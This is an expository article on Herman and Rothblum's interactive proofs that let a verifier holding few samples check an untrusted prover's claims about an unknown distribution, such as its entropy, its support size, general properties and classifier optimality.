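# Guy Rothblum and Tal Herman on interactive proofs for claims about unknown distributions

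## The problem: checking a claim about data you have barely sampled

In theoretical computer science, interactive proofs for distribution properties are protocols that let someone with only a few samples from an unknown probability distribution check a claim about it made by a better-informed but untrusted party. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) gives the example of a data analysis firm that sells conclusions it says it reached by collecting and analyzing a large sample. A client who can draw a small sample from the same source wants to know whether the conclusions are right. The client could find out by repeating the whole analysis, but would then have had little reason to pay the firm.

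Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum are theoretical computer scientists who were at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel when they published their first paper on this question in April 2022. By October 2025, their papers listed Herman at UC Berkeley and Rothblum at Apple.

The client needs some data of its own. If it has none, a dishonest firm can pick a distribution that fits its claim and answer every question as an honest firm would if that distribution were the real one. The client would have no way to tell the two firms apart. The problem is therefore to find how few samples the client needs when it can also question the firm.

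### The model

Let D be an unknown distribution over N possible outcomes, numbered 1 to N. N is the domain size, and it gets large quickly. For example, a questionnaire with twenty yes-or-no questions has about a million possible sets of answers. A sample is one independent draw from D, and a party's sample complexity is the number of draws it needs.

A property is a set of distributions, such as the set of all distributions with Shannon entropy k. The entropy H(D) = Σ D(x) log(1/D(x)) measures how unpredictable a draw from D is. Claiming that D has entropy k means claiming that D belongs to this set.

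No finite sample can separate D from another distribution that differs from it by a hair, so the client can only hope to check a claim approximately. The usual yardstick is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities:

TV(D, D′) = ½ Σ |D(x) − D′(x)|

The total variation distance between D and D′ runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. For example, the uniform distribution on all N outcomes is at distance ½ from the uniform distribution on half of them. Half of the outcomes fall from probability 1/N to 0 and the other half rise from 1/N to 2/N, so the absolute differences add up to 1, and the distance is half that sum. D is ε-far from a property if its distance from every distribution in the property is at least ε.

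A tester is an algorithm that has samples from D and no other help. It must accept with probability at least 2/3 if D has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if D is ε-far from it. Running the tester several times and taking the majority answer brings these probabilities as close to 1 as desired. If D lacks the property but is not ε-far from it, the tester may give either answer.

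Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, added a second party. The tester becomes a verifier, who draws samples and also exchanges messages with a prover, and the prover claims that D has the property. Biswas, Bun and colleagues call the verifier data-poor and the prover data-rich, which is a fair summary of the arrangement. Such a protocol has to meet two conditions:

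- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability.
- Soundness: if D is ε-far from the property, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

Soundness must hold even against a cheating prover that knows D exactly, knows the protocol and has unlimited computing power. The prover lacks only what the verifier keeps private, which can include samples and coin flips.

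Real data rarely fit a property exactly, so a verifier that may reject anything short of a perfect fit is of limited use. Tolerant verification uses two thresholds instead of one. The verifier must accept if D is within ε_c of the property and reject if D is at least ε_f away, where ε_c is smaller than ε_f. The client can also use this to check the firm's claim that D is at distance δ from the property. If the client sets ε_c = δ and ε_f = δ + ρ, acceptance is good evidence that the true distance is below δ + ρ. This check catches a firm that understates the distance, while detecting an overstatement is a separate and sometimes far easier task.

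Much of the work concerns label-invariant properties, whose truth doesn't depend on how the outcomes are named. Having entropy k is label-invariant because entropy depends only on the list of probabilities. Being uniform on all N outcomes and having exactly M possible outcomes are also label-invariant. Being supported on the odd numbers (giving every even number probability zero) is not label-invariant. A fair coin flip between outcomes 1 and 3 has this property but loses it if outcome 3 is renamed 2, although its entropy stays at one bit.

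### The cost without a prover

How much the client stands to save depends on what it would pay alone, and that varies a good deal with the question.

Testing whether D is uniform takes relatively few samples. The tester counts collisions, cases where the same outcome appears twice among the samples. Two draws from D coincide with probability Σ D(x)², which is 1/N if D is uniform and at least (1 + 4ε²)/N if D is ε-far from uniform. Among s samples there are about s²/2 pairs, so a uniform D produces around s²/(2N) collisions, give or take the square root of that number. A relative increase of 4ε² is detectable above this random variation once s reaches the order of √N/ε². Herman and Rothblum (2022) recount in *Verifying The Unseen* that a series of papers established that this many samples are both sufficient and necessary.

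Estimating a quantity takes many more samples. In *Estimating the Unseen* (2011), Valiant and Valiant showed that on the order of N/log N samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate entropy or support size, the number of outcomes with nonzero probability. (The support size result assumes that every possible outcome has probability at least 1/N. Otherwise any number of outcomes could have so little total probability that the samples would miss them all.) In *The Power of Linear Estimators*, they found the same order of growth for the distance from uniform. Estimating how far D is from uniform therefore takes nearly N samples, compared with about √N for testing whether D is uniform.

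For label-invariant questions, the only useful information in a sample is its pattern of repeats, meaning how many outcomes appear once, how many twice, and so on. Valiant and Valiant constructed pairs of distributions with very different entropies or support sizes whose samples show almost the same pattern until the sample size gets close to N. Given only a smaller sample, an algorithm can't reliably tell the two distributions apart.

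For N = 1,000,000, √N is 1,000 and N/log N is roughly 72,000 (with the natural logarithm). The gap widens fast, and for N equal to a trillion the two numbers are a million and about 36 billion. These figures indicate growth rather than exact sample sizes, because they ignore constants and the dependence on ε. At ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε² is already 100.

### Two simple solutions

The client could ignore the firm and learn D itself. On the order of N/ε² samples are enough to write down a distribution within ε of D, and the client can work out whatever it wants from that. This requires no communication and no trust in the firm, but the client hoped to avoid drawing that many samples.

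In Chiesa and Gur's general protocol, by contrast, the prover sends a complete description of a distribution, D̃, and claims that it is D. The verifier first computes whether D̃ has the property, or very nearly has it, which takes no samples. It then tests whether its own samples fit D̃. This takes only O(√N/ε²) samples, because testing a match with a known distribution requires about as many samples as testing uniformity.

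Suppose D is ε-far from the property. If D̃ is more than ε/3 away from D, the matching test rejects. If D̃ is within ε/3 of D, then by the triangle inequality D̃ is at least 2ε/3 from the property, and the verifier sees this from the description and rejects. Exact probabilities may take infinitely many digits to write down, so the honest prover rounds them, and the verifier uses a matching test that tolerates the rounding error.

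Chiesa and Gur's protocol works for every property, label-invariant or not, with a single message. But the message is long, on the order of N log N bits, or about 20 million bits for a million outcomes. The verifier has to read all of it, so its running time is at least of order N.

The verifier sometimes needs very few samples if the prover sends a long message. For example, if the claim is that D has at most N/2 possible outcomes, the prover can list them. The verifier then draws on the order of 1/ε samples and rejects if any sample is not on the list.

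If the only communication is one message from the firm, a short message can't save the client many samples. Chiesa and Gur proved that, for every property, the message's length in bits times the verifier's sample complexity is at least on the order of the number of samples a tester needs alone. In their argument, a tester without a prover draws one batch of samples, tries every possible p-bit message on it, and accepts if any message would have convinced the verifier. There are 2^p messages, so the chance of error on each has to fall below 2^−p, which takes about p times as many samples as the verifier used. A 100-bit message from the firm can therefore cut the client's sampling by a factor of about a hundred at best. The argument requires the message to be independent of the client's samples, so it fails once the client can send the firm questions that depend on those samples.

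Ideally, a protocol would keep the verifier's samples, the verifier's running time and the communication all well below N. Herman and Rothblum got all three down to about √N for label-invariant properties, and *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) did so with an honest prover that runs in feasible time. But *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) later proved that, for several natural properties, the prover must draw on the order of N samples if the verifier is to save anything.

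### Why the verifier needs about √N samples

For claims like these, the verifier also needs at least about √N samples, because of the birthday paradox. Suppose the firm claims that D is uniform on all N outcomes, but D is actually uniform on a randomly chosen half of them, and the client doesn't know which half.

If N is a million and the client draws 100 samples, the samples form 4,950 pairs. Each pair matches with probability 1/N if the claim is true and 2/N if it is false, so the expected number of collisions is about 0.005 or 0.01, respectively. At least 99 times in 100, the client sees 100 different outcomes. Because the half was chosen at random, every list of 100 different outcomes is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the sample doesn't help the client tell which. With 1,000 samples, the expected numbers of collisions rise to about 0.5 and 1, and the client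 can begin to tell the two cases apart.

The firm's messages cannot make up for this. A dishonest firm can behave exactly as an honest one would if D were uniform on all N outcomes, and it needs no data to do so because the uniform distribution is already known. Until an outcome repeats, the client's samples and the whole conversation look the same in both cases. A client that accepts the true claim, as completeness requires, will therefore also accept the false one, which is off by a distance of ½.

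Chiesa and Gur proved the bound for protocols with a single message. Herman and Rothblum observed that the same argument covers any amount of interaction, and their version also gives the right dependence on ε. Only one distribution is uniform on all N outcomes, so a tester can compute the honest prover's answers itself and run both sides of the protocol. Any protocol for verifying uniformity therefore becomes a tester that draws no more samples than the verifier did. Testers need on the order of √N/ε² samples, so verifiers do too, regardless of message length or the verifier's computing power.

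The same two distributions show that checking some other claims also takes at least about √N samples. Their entropies differ by one bit, their support sizes are N and N/2, and their distances from uniform are 0 and ½. As Herman and Rothblum point out, a verifier that could check any of these quantities with far fewer samples could tell the two distributions apart. For these quantities, though, a client working alone needs about N/log N samples, so a prover could still greatly reduce the number.

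The bound also depends on the direction of the claim. If the firm claims that D is *far* from uniform, the client can check this with a number of samples that does not grow with N. The client flips a coin in secret, sends the firm either a sample from D or a uniformly random outcome, and asks which it was. If D is uniform on half of the outcomes, a firm that knows which half can answer correctly three times in four. If D is uniform on all of them, the firm can do no better than chance, and a few dozen rounds will expose the false claim. Chiesa and Gur used a similar method for the property that no two neighbouring numbers both have positive probability, which testers need about √N samples to check. For any fixed ε, their verifier draws a constant number of samples, moves each one up by 1 or leaves it alone according to a secret coin flip, and asks the prover for the original. If D has the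 property, the prover can always tell, since only one of the two candidates is possible under D. If D is far from having it, some samples could have come from either of two neighbours, so the prover has to guess.

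## Verifying entropy, support size and other label-invariant properties

Herman and Rothblum's 2022 protocol works for any label-invariant property and needs little more than √N samples. The verifier gets a short summary of D with the prover's help, tests the summary against its own samples, and then uses it to determine whether the claim is true.

### The bucket histogram

The summary is a bucket histogram, which groups outcomes of similar probability. For a small accuracy parameter τ, bucket j contains every outcome x with

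e^(jτ)/N ≤ D(x) < e^((j+1)τ)/N

and the histogram records the total probability p_j of each bucket. Probabilities in the same bucket differ by a factor of at most e^τ, or about 1% if τ = 0.01. Outcomes with probability below τ²/N share one bottom bucket, since even N of them add up to at most τ². With N = 600,000 and τ = 0.01, about 2,250 numbers replace 600,000 probabilities.

Whether D has a label-invariant property depends only on its list of probabilities, and the histogram gives that list almost exactly. If a bucket has total probability p_j and each member has probability near e^(jτ)/N, it must have about p_j·N·e^(−jτ) members. Two distributions with the same histogram are therefore within a distance of order τ of each other, after a suitable renaming of outcomes. Renaming doesn't affect the distance from a label-invariant property, so the histogram is enough to estimate that distance.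 Entropy and support size follow from short sums:

H(D) ≈ Σ p_j log(N·e^(−jτ))

support size ≈ Σ p_j·N·e^(−jτ)

The sum for support size is reliable only if no possible outcome has a probability far below 1/N. For entropy, a histogram at distance ρ from D can give an error of order ρ log N, so the verifier has to ask for a finer histogram as N grows. This increases the protocol's complexity by only logarithmic factors.

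For other label-invariant properties, the prover also sends the histogram of a distribution that has the property and is close to D. The verifier checks that this histogram fits the property and computes its distance from the histogram of D. For the check to be fast, the verifier needs a procedure that decides from a histogram, in time polynomial in log N, whether the property holds. Herman and Rothblum consider this a mild assumption and give such procedures for several natural properties. The main difficulty is obtaining a histogram of D that the verifier can trust.

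### Tags and collisions

In the 2022 protocol, the verifier draws s = Õ(√N) samples from D and sends them to the prover. The prover tags each sample with the number of the bucket it claims the sample belongs to. The verifier takes the fraction of samples with tag j as its estimate of p_j. If the tags are correct, the number of samples needed for this estimate depends on the desired accuracy and the number of buckets, which grows only with log N.

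To test the tags, the verifier draws s fresh samples, keeps them secret, and counts how often they collide with outcomes from the first batch. An outcome x should appear about s·D(x) times in the fresh batch. If m samples in the first batch have tag j and the tags are correct, the verifier expects about m·s·e^(jτ)/N collisions with them. It rejects if the count clearly differs from this for any bucket with a significant share of the samples.

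A prover can lie and still pass this test. Suppose that N = 600,000 and the prover claims that D is uniform on 300,000 outcomes, each with probability 2/N. In fact, 300,000 outcomes have probability 1/N and another 100,000 have probability 3/N. The closest uniform distribution on 300,000 outcomes covers the 100,000 likelier outcomes and 200,000 of the others. It is 1/N too low on each of the likelier outcomes and misses 100,000 outcomes of probability 1/N, so the claim is off by a distance of 200,000/N, or 1/3.

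The cheating prover gives every sample the tag for probability 2/N. If each batch contains 10,000 samples, the verifier expects 10,000 × 10,000 × 2/N ≈ 333 collisions. (√N is only about 775, but a larger batch makes the numbers easier to read.) Half of the verifier's samples are actually outcomes of probability 1/N and half are of probability 3/N. The average is 2/N, so the verifier finds about 333 collisions and the test passes. If the prover had used the tag for 1/N instead, the verifier would have expected 167 collisions, found 333 and rejected.

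The collision test therefore forces the *average* of D(x) over the samples with each tag to be correct. To pass, a cheating prover has to mix outcomes of higher and lower probability under the same tag.

### The entropy check

Such mixing makes the true entropy higher than the tags imply. The entropy of D is the average of log(1/D(x)) when x is drawn from D. Because log(1/p) is convex in p, this average is at least log(1/a) by Jensen's inequality, where a is the average of D(x), with equality only if all possible outcomes have the same probability.

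In the example, a = 2/N, so the entropy is at least log 300,000, or 18.19 bits. This is exactly the entropy of the prover's claimed distribution. But the elements in D's support have two different probabilities, and D's true entropy is ½ log N + ½ log(N/3), or 18.40 bits. The prover has understated it by about 0.21 bits.

Herman and Rothblum proved a lower bound on this gap. Suppose that two draws from D coincide with probability within a factor of 1 ± γ of 1/K, and that D is at distance at least σ from every uniform distribution on K outcomes. Then the entropy of D, in natural logarithms, exceeds log K by at least σ²/32 − γ. The bound can be far below the actual gap. In the example, where σ = 1/3 and γ = 0, it is only about 0.005 bits. If the prover uses many tags, the proof splits D into one part per tag and applies the bound to each part. It again follows that a prover that lies substantially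 and passes the collision test has claimed too little entropy.

An upper bound on entropy is much easier to verify than a lower bound. For this step, Herman and Rothblum used a protocol from research on statistical zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier of a claim while revealing almost nothing else. Let k be the entropy that the tags imply, and suppose that the true entropy is at least k + ν if the prover is cheating. The check then has three steps:

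1. The verifier draws t new samples from D and picks a random hash function that turns any sequence of t outcomes into a string of about t(k + ν/2) bits.
2. It flips a coin in secret. Depending on the result, it sends the prover either the hash of its t samples or a uniformly random string of the same length, together with the hash function.
3. The prover says which kind of string it received, and the verifier rejects if the answer is wrong.

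If D has entropy k, a sequence of t draws is almost always one of about 2^(tk) likely sequences. Their hashes make up a tiny fraction of all the strings, so an honest prover can tell a hash from a random string. If the entropy is k + ν, there are about 2^(t(k+ν)) likely sequences, many more than there are strings. Their hashes are then spread almost evenly over the strings, and the prover can do little better than guess, so a few repetitions expose the false claim.

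This check makes the honest prover slow. The quantity log(1/D(x)) can vary by order log N from one draw to the next, so the verifier has to average many draws to get close to the entropy. The 2022 protocol sets t = 900 log²N/ν², which in the example comes to about 7.7 million samples and a string of 140 million bits. To find out whether the string is the hash of a likely sequence, the honest prover searches through the likely sequences by brute force. Their number is N raised to a power that grows with log N, so the running time grows faster than any polynomial in N, although the prover needs only polynomially many samples.

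As described so far, the protocol takes four messages, because the verifier has to see the tags before it knows k. Herman and Rothblum cut this to two. The verifier sends a separate entropy challenge for each possible value of k, suitably rounded, along with its first batch of samples. The prover returns the tags and answers only the challenge that matches them. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) call the protocol "rather involved", and most of the complexity comes from the entropy check.

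### Hiding uniform samples among the real ones

In 2023, Herman and Rothblum replaced the entropy check with one that requires no hashing. It uses the average of 1/D(x) instead of the average of log(1/D(x)). When x is drawn from D, the average of 1/D(x) is Σ D(x)·(1/D(x)), summed over the outcomes with nonzero probability, which equals the number of those outcomes. The verifier can estimate the size of a set by drawing uniformly from all N outcomes and measuring the fraction that lands in the set. It can't recognize the set's members by itself, so it has to ask the prover without revealing which samples are uniform.

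The verifier flips a coin 2s times, where s is again Õ(√N). Each time, it draws either a sample from D or a uniformly random outcome, depending on the coin. It sends all 2s samples to the prover and keeps the coin flips secret. The prover tags every sample with its bucket under D, wherever it came from, or marks it as outside the support if D gives it probability zero. After receiving the tags, the verifier does the rest without further communication.

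The verifier first rejects if the prover has marked any sample from D as outside the support, or given the same outcome two different tags. Next, for each tag j, it compares v_j, the fraction of the samples from D with that tag, to w_j, the fraction of the uniform samples with that tag. If the tags are correct, bucket j has about v_j·N·e^(−jτ) members, so w_j should be close to v_j·e^(−jτ). Finally, the verifier runs the collision test on a fresh batch of samples from D, as in the 2022 protocol.

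These tests put two conditions on the outcomes with tag j. E_j denotes the average over samples from D that the prover tags j.

The collision test gives the condition on D(x). There are about s·v_j such samples in the first batch, and each collides with an expected s·D(x) samples in the fresh batch. The expected total is s²·v_j·E_j[D(x)], while correct tags would give s²·v_j·e^(jτ)/N. To pass, the prover needs

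E_j[D(x)] ≈ e^(jτ)/N.

The condition on 1/D(x) comes from the secret coin flips. A uniform draw produces outcome x with probability 1/N, and a draw from D produces it with probability D(x). Uniform samples of x therefore appear 1/(N·D(x)) times as often as samples of x from D. The prover can choose a tag based on the outcome, but not on where the sample came from. Whatever it does to the samples from D, it also does, in the same proportion, to uniform samples of the same outcomes. This gives w_j ≈ v_j·E_j[1/(N·D(x))], and since w_j has to be close to v_j·e^(−jτ), the prover needs

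E_j[1/D(x)] ≈ N·e^(−jτ).

If both conditions hold exactly, the average of 1/D(x) equals 1 divided by the average of D(x). But 1/p is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality the average of 1/D(x) is strictly larger unless D(x) is the same for every outcome with tag j. By the condition on D(x), this shared probability must be e^(jτ)/N, so the tags are correct. Giving tag j to outcomes that D never produces wouldn't help the prover either, because this raises w_j, which mixing has already made too large.

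The conditions hold only approximately, because of random variation and the width of the buckets. Herman and Rothblum proved that an average error of σ in the tags creates a discrepancy of order σ² between the two tests. They set τ = σ²/500 so that this discrepancy exceeds the ordinary imprecision.

### The example again

In the example, suppose the verifier has about 10,000 samples from D and 10,000 uniform ones. The prover claims that D has 300,000 possible outcomes, half of the domain, so about 5,000 of the uniform samples should have the tag for probability 2/N. But D really has 400,000, and about 6,667 uniform samples land on them. If the prover gives all of these that tag, they make up two thirds of the uniform samples instead of half, and the verifier rejects because random variation would typically shift the count by only about 50.

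The prover could try to remove the surplus by marking about 1,667 of these uniform samples as outside the support, but it can't tell which samples are uniform. An outcome of probability 1/N is equally likely to have come from D or from a uniform draw. An outcome of probability 3/N came from D with probability 3/4, so marking it is even riskier. Each false mark on a different outcome therefore has at least a 50% chance of hitting a sample from D, and the verifier rejects after a single hit. Ten false marks would escape detection with probability below 1/1,000, and they would barely reduce the surplus.

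A prover can falsely mark many outcomes with probability far below 1/N as outside the support without getting caught, since a sample of such an outcome almost certainly came from a uniform draw. But outcomes with probability below τ/N have a total probability of less than τ, so these lies have little effect on the histogram.

### Outcomes with high probability

Very likely outcomes cause a different problem. If an outcome has probability above 1/√N, fewer than one in √N of its appearances comes from a uniform draw. Among Õ(√N) samples, the prover could give false tags to many of these appearances without affecting any uniform sample, so comparing v_j with w_j would not detect the false tags. Collision counts also vary too much when a few outcomes dominate, so the 2022 protocol needs special treatment for these outcomes too.

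In both protocols, the verifier handles high-probability outcomes without the prover. It draws Õ(√N) samples and lists every outcome it sees. With high probability, the list includes all outcomes with probability above roughly τ/√N. The list can't be longer than the number of samples, so learning the probabilities of its members takes only Õ(√N) further samples. For the remaining outcomes, the verifier runs the protocol with the prover and discards any sample that is on the list. It then merges the two histograms. It can ignore either group of outcomes if that group has very little total probability.

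### What the protocols achieve

Let ρ = ε_f − ε_c be the gap between the thresholds in tolerant verification. The 2023 protocol takes two messages. The verifier's sample count, its running time and the communication are all Õ(√N) times a polynomial in 1/ρ, the same bounds as in 2022. The honest prover now needs Õ(N) samples and Õ(N) time, again times a polynomial in 1/ρ, if it can quickly find a nearby distribution with the property. The prover doesn't have to know D exactly, because the tests tolerate a tag that is off by one bucket. For entropy, support size and distance from uniform, proving the answer therefore takes only logarithmic factors more samples than the N/log N needed to find it.

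These bounds describe growth for large N, and the constants in the proofs are enormous. For N = 600,000 and the loosest accuracy the theorem allows, the formula in the 2022 paper gives more than 10^35 samples for the verifier, and the 2023 proof requires more than 10^17. The verifier would need far fewer samples to learn D by itself. Much smaller samples might work in practice, as the calculations with 10,000 samples suggest, but the proofs don't establish how small they can be.

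Both protocols require the verifier to keep its coin flips secret, although *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) later gave versions that don't. Both also give the verifier a histogram of the whole distribution, even though it may need only a single number. Canonne and colleagues see this as a drawback for a company that sells data and wants to reveal as little as possible before the sale.

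The 2023 protocol gives the verifier a list of samples from D with a probability for each, and guarantees that these probabilities are close to correct on average. Because the list shows which outcome has which probability, it can also help with properties that depend on the names of the outcomes, for which a histogram isn't enough. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) adds random noise to the checks that use the verifier's samples, to protect the privacy of the data, and still obtains such a list.

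## General properties and machine-learning claims

A bucket histogram shows how likely the outcomes are but not what they are, and most data analysis depends on the outcomes themselves. Suppose D is a random draw from a dataset of a million different patient records. Every such dataset has the same histogram, with a million outcomes of probability one in a million, whether the patients are children or pensioners. The histogram therefore can't help a client check a claim about how illness varies with age or how well a classifier predicts illness.

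Some of these claims don't require a prover. However large N is, the client needs only on the order of 1/ε² samples to estimate the share of patients over 65, or the error rate of one classifier, to within ε. A prover is more useful for claims that involve all of D, such as the claim that D is monotone. For the questionnaire with twenty yes-or-no questions, this means that changing an answer from no to yes never makes a set of answers less likely. According to Herman and Rothblum, the best known tester for monotonicity needs on the order of N/(ε² log N) samples.

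### Hiding questions among the prover's questions

*Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) gives a protocol for claims of this kind in which the number of samples the verifier takes, its running time and the amount of communication are all below N for large N. The protocol covers any property that a low-depth Boolean circuit can approximately decide from the full list of probabilities. A low-depth circuit has only short chains of steps that depend on one another, so many processors could run it quickly in parallel. A variant covers computations that need little memory.

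The protocol encodes D as a string of bits and runs a proof of proximity on the string. Such a proof normally lets a verifier check that a long string passes some computation, or is close to a string that does, while reading only a few bits. Here the verifier can't read any bits directly, because it doesn't know D.

The method is easiest to follow if D is uniform over an unknown set of S outcomes, where both parties know the size S and S is a constant fraction of N. The string then has N bits, with a 1 for each outcome in the set and a 0 for every other outcome.

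1. The verifier shuffles the positions at random, so that the prover can't exploit where the 1s lie.
2. The two parties run the interactive part of the proof of proximity, for which the verifier doesn't need the string. This divides the string into blocks and produces a claim about the contents of each block. If the string is far from passing the computation, a constant fraction of these claims are false.
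3. The verifier asks the prover for all the bits in r of the blocks. It chooses each block by a secret coin flip, either at random or by drawing a sample from D and taking the block that contains it.
4. The verifier rejects if the bits contradict the claim about any of these blocks, if the share of 1s in the randomly chosen blocks is clearly wrong, or if the prover has put a 0 at the position of any of its samples.

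To defend false claims, a cheating prover has to misreport bits in many blocks. If it only turned 0s into 1s, there would be too many 1s, so it also has to turn many 1s into 0s. The verifier may have sampled any of those positions, and the prover can't tell which, so with enough blocks the verifier will almost certainly catch it.

This special case takes only about N^(1/3) samples and N^(2/3) bits of communication. The √N lower bound doesn't apply here because it relies on two distributions with different support sizes, and in this case both parties know the support size in advance.

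For a general D, the string is a hash table. The protocol divides each outcome's probability into small units of γ/N, and a hash function assigns a table position to each pair of outcome and unit number. An outcome with five units has a 1 at its positions for units 1 to 5. To recover its probability, one looks up its positions in order until the first 0. Different pairs sometimes share a position, so the table must be long enough to keep the resulting errors small.

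Hiding questions is now harder for the verifier. It can draw an outcome x from D, but it doesn't know how many units x has, so it doesn't know which positions should contain a 1. It therefore guesses a random power of two as the number of units, picks a unit number up to that guess, and hides the corresponding position among its queries. After the prover returns the bits, the verifier reveals its samples and uses the 2023 protocol to get a probability for each one. The bit should be 1 if x has at least as many units as the unit number the verifier picked. A prover that answered 0 can try to hide this by understating the probability of x, but the 2023 protocol detects substantial understatement.

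This last check is expensive. If the blocks have u bits, the false answers may make up only about 1/u of the hidden queries with good guesses, and the prover can cover them up with an error of about 1/u² in the probabilities. The 2023 protocol needs on the order of √N/σ^8.5 samples to detect an error of σ, which here comes to √N·u^17. The communication is about N/u bits for the proof of proximity plus u bits for each sample. Setting u to about N^(1/38) balances these two amounts and gives

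verifier samples: Õ(N^(1−1/19))

communication: Õ(N^(1−1/38))

These bounds are from the May 2024 version. In a summary on Apple's website, Herman and Rothblum give the looser bound of N^0.99 for both.

For N = 1,000,000, N^(1/19) is about 2, so the verifier needs about half of N samples, before counting logarithmic factors, constants and the dependence on accuracy, which would easily cancel the saving. For a trillion outcomes, the factor is still only about 4. If a better protocol for checking probabilities lowered the exponent from 8.5 to 2, matching the known lower bound, the verifier would need about N^(5/6) samples, which is a tenth of N for a million outcomes. The current result shows that a prover with unlimited computing power can help with general properties, but it offers no practical saving.

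### Committing to a distribution

Verification takes far fewer resources if the verifier only needs protection from provers with feasible computing power. Protocols with this weaker guarantee are called argument systems. Herman and Rothblum's 2025 argument system modifies Chiesa and Gur's protocol so that the prover sends a short fingerprint of a distribution's description, rather than the complete description, and reveals only the parts the verifier asks about.

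The fingerprint has to stop the prover from changing its answer about one outcome depending on what else the verifier asks, and from quoting probabilities that don't add up to 1.

The prover builds a binary tree with one leaf for each outcome, labelled with that outcome's probability. The label of every other node contains the sum of its two children's probabilities and a hash of their labels. The root's label, whose total should be 1, is the fingerprint. To reveal a probability, the prover sends the labels of the nodes on the path from the root to the leaf and of those nodes' siblings. The verifier checks the sums and the hashes. For a million outcomes, the path has about 20 steps.

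Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The root then has two children with probability 0.5 each. To reveal outcome 3, the prover sends its probability of 0.2, its sibling's probability of 0.3, and the labels of the two nodes above. To give outcome 3 a different probability later, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. Such inputs exist because the hash is shorter than its input. The protocol relies on collision resistance, the standard cryptographic assumption that no feasible algorithm can find them.

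Let Q be the distribution to which the prover has committed. The verifier can make four types of query:

- the probability of an outcome x under Q;
- the total probability of outcomes 1 to x;
- the smallest outcome at which this running total reaches a given value μ;
- a random sample from Q.

The same path is enough to answer all of them. In the example, the running total at outcome 3 is 0.7, which is the 0.5 to its left plus its own 0.2. To draw a sample, the verifier picks μ at random between 0 and 1 and asks for the outcome at which the running total reaches μ.

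Next, the verifier tests whether Q matches D. Herman and Rothblum showed that a known test that uses O(√N/ε²) samples needs only samples from Q and the probabilities of particular outcomes, both of which the tree provides. If the test passes, Q is close to D, and the verifier can keep querying Q without drawing more samples from D. They call this a verified distribution oracle. It is almost enough by itself for label-invariant properties, because the verifier can draw samples from Q, ask for their probabilities and build a histogram.

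For other properties, the computation on Q may be too demanding for the verifier, so the prover does it and proves the result. The two parties treat Q as a sorted string in which each outcome appears in proportion to its probability. In the example, the ten-symbol string is 1222233444. The verifier can read any symbol with one query. The sixth symbol, for instance, is 3, because the running total of probabilities reaches 0.6 at that outcome. A computationally sound proof of proximity then shows that the string passes the computation or is close to one that does, and the verifier reads only about 1/ε symbols.

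The protocol takes four messages. It works for any property whose distance from a fully described distribution can be approximated in polynomial time. It also extends to some harder problems if the prover has extra information that makes the answer easy to check, such as the keys to encrypted data. The verifier needs Õ(√N/ε²) samples, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

### How the protocols compare

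In this table, ρ is again the gap between the thresholds for accepting and rejecting, and "poly" stands for an unspecified polynomial.

| Protocol | Properties | Verifier's samples | Communication | Honest prover's samples | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description (2017) | All | O(√N/ρ²) | Õ(N) | None counted; the prover knows D | None |
| Tags and entropy check (2022) | Label-invariant | Õ(√N)·poly(1/ρ) | Õ(√N)·poly(1/ρ) | Polynomial in N | None |
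| Tags and uniform samples (2023) | Label-invariant | Õ(√N)·poly(1/ρ) | Õ(√N)·poly(1/ρ) | Õ(N)·poly(1/ρ) | None |
| Hidden queries (2024) | Decidable with low depth or little memory | Õ(N^(18/19))·poly(1/ρ) | Õ(N^(37/38))·poly(1/ρ), plus a term for the circuit's depth | Õ(N)·poly(1/ρ) | None |
| Hash tree (2025) | Decidable in polynomial time | Õ(√N/ρ²) | Õ(√N/ρ²), times a factor for the hash's security | Õ(N)·poly(1/ρ) | Collision-resistant hashing |

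Herman's public-coin protocol for label-invariant properties needs more samples than the private-coin ones, about N^(2/3) according to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*.

A protocol's dependence on accuracy can matter more than its dependence on N. For N = 1,000,000 and an accuracy of 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the hash-tree protocol needs 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 samples, while learning D takes 100 million. Checking probabilities by the 2023 method, with its exponent of 8.5, takes 1,000 × 10^8.5, or about 300 billion samples. At this accuracy, the 2023 method needs fewer samples than learning D only when N exceeds about 10 trillion. Halving the permitted error multiplies the hash-tree protocol's samples by 4 and the 2023 method's by about 360.

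### Checking that no better classifier exists

Herman and Rothblum apply both general protocols to machine learning. Suppose a firm has trained a classifier on a dataset of N labelled records, and the client can draw random records from the same dataset. The firm claims that its classifier gets 10% of the records wrong and that no classifier in some class H gets fewer than 8% wrong. H might contain all rules that answer "yes" when a measurement falls into one of at most k ranges.

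The client can check the 10% with a modest sample. The claim about H is harder to check because it concerns every classifier in the class, including ones that neither party has looked at. The obvious way to check it is to run a training algorithm on the whole dataset and see whether it finds a better one.

The protocols express this computation as a property of D, here the distribution of a uniformly random record from the dataset. A dataset has the property if the training algorithm, run on all of it, finds no classifier with an error below 8%. The firm proves that the client's dataset has this property or is close to having it, without the client ever running the algorithm.

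If the firm is lying, the dataset is far from the property. Suppose some classifier in H gets only 5% of the records wrong. The event that this classifier is wrong then has probability 0.05 under D but at least 0.08 under any distribution that fits the firm's claim. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, so D is at least 0.03 from all of these distributions. A verifier that rejects at distance 0.03 will detect the false claim.

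This reasoning requires a training algorithm guaranteed to find nearly the best classifier in H. Neural network training generally has no such guarantee. The 2024 protocol also requires the algorithm to have low depth or use little memory, while the 2025 protocol works with any polynomial-time algorithm.

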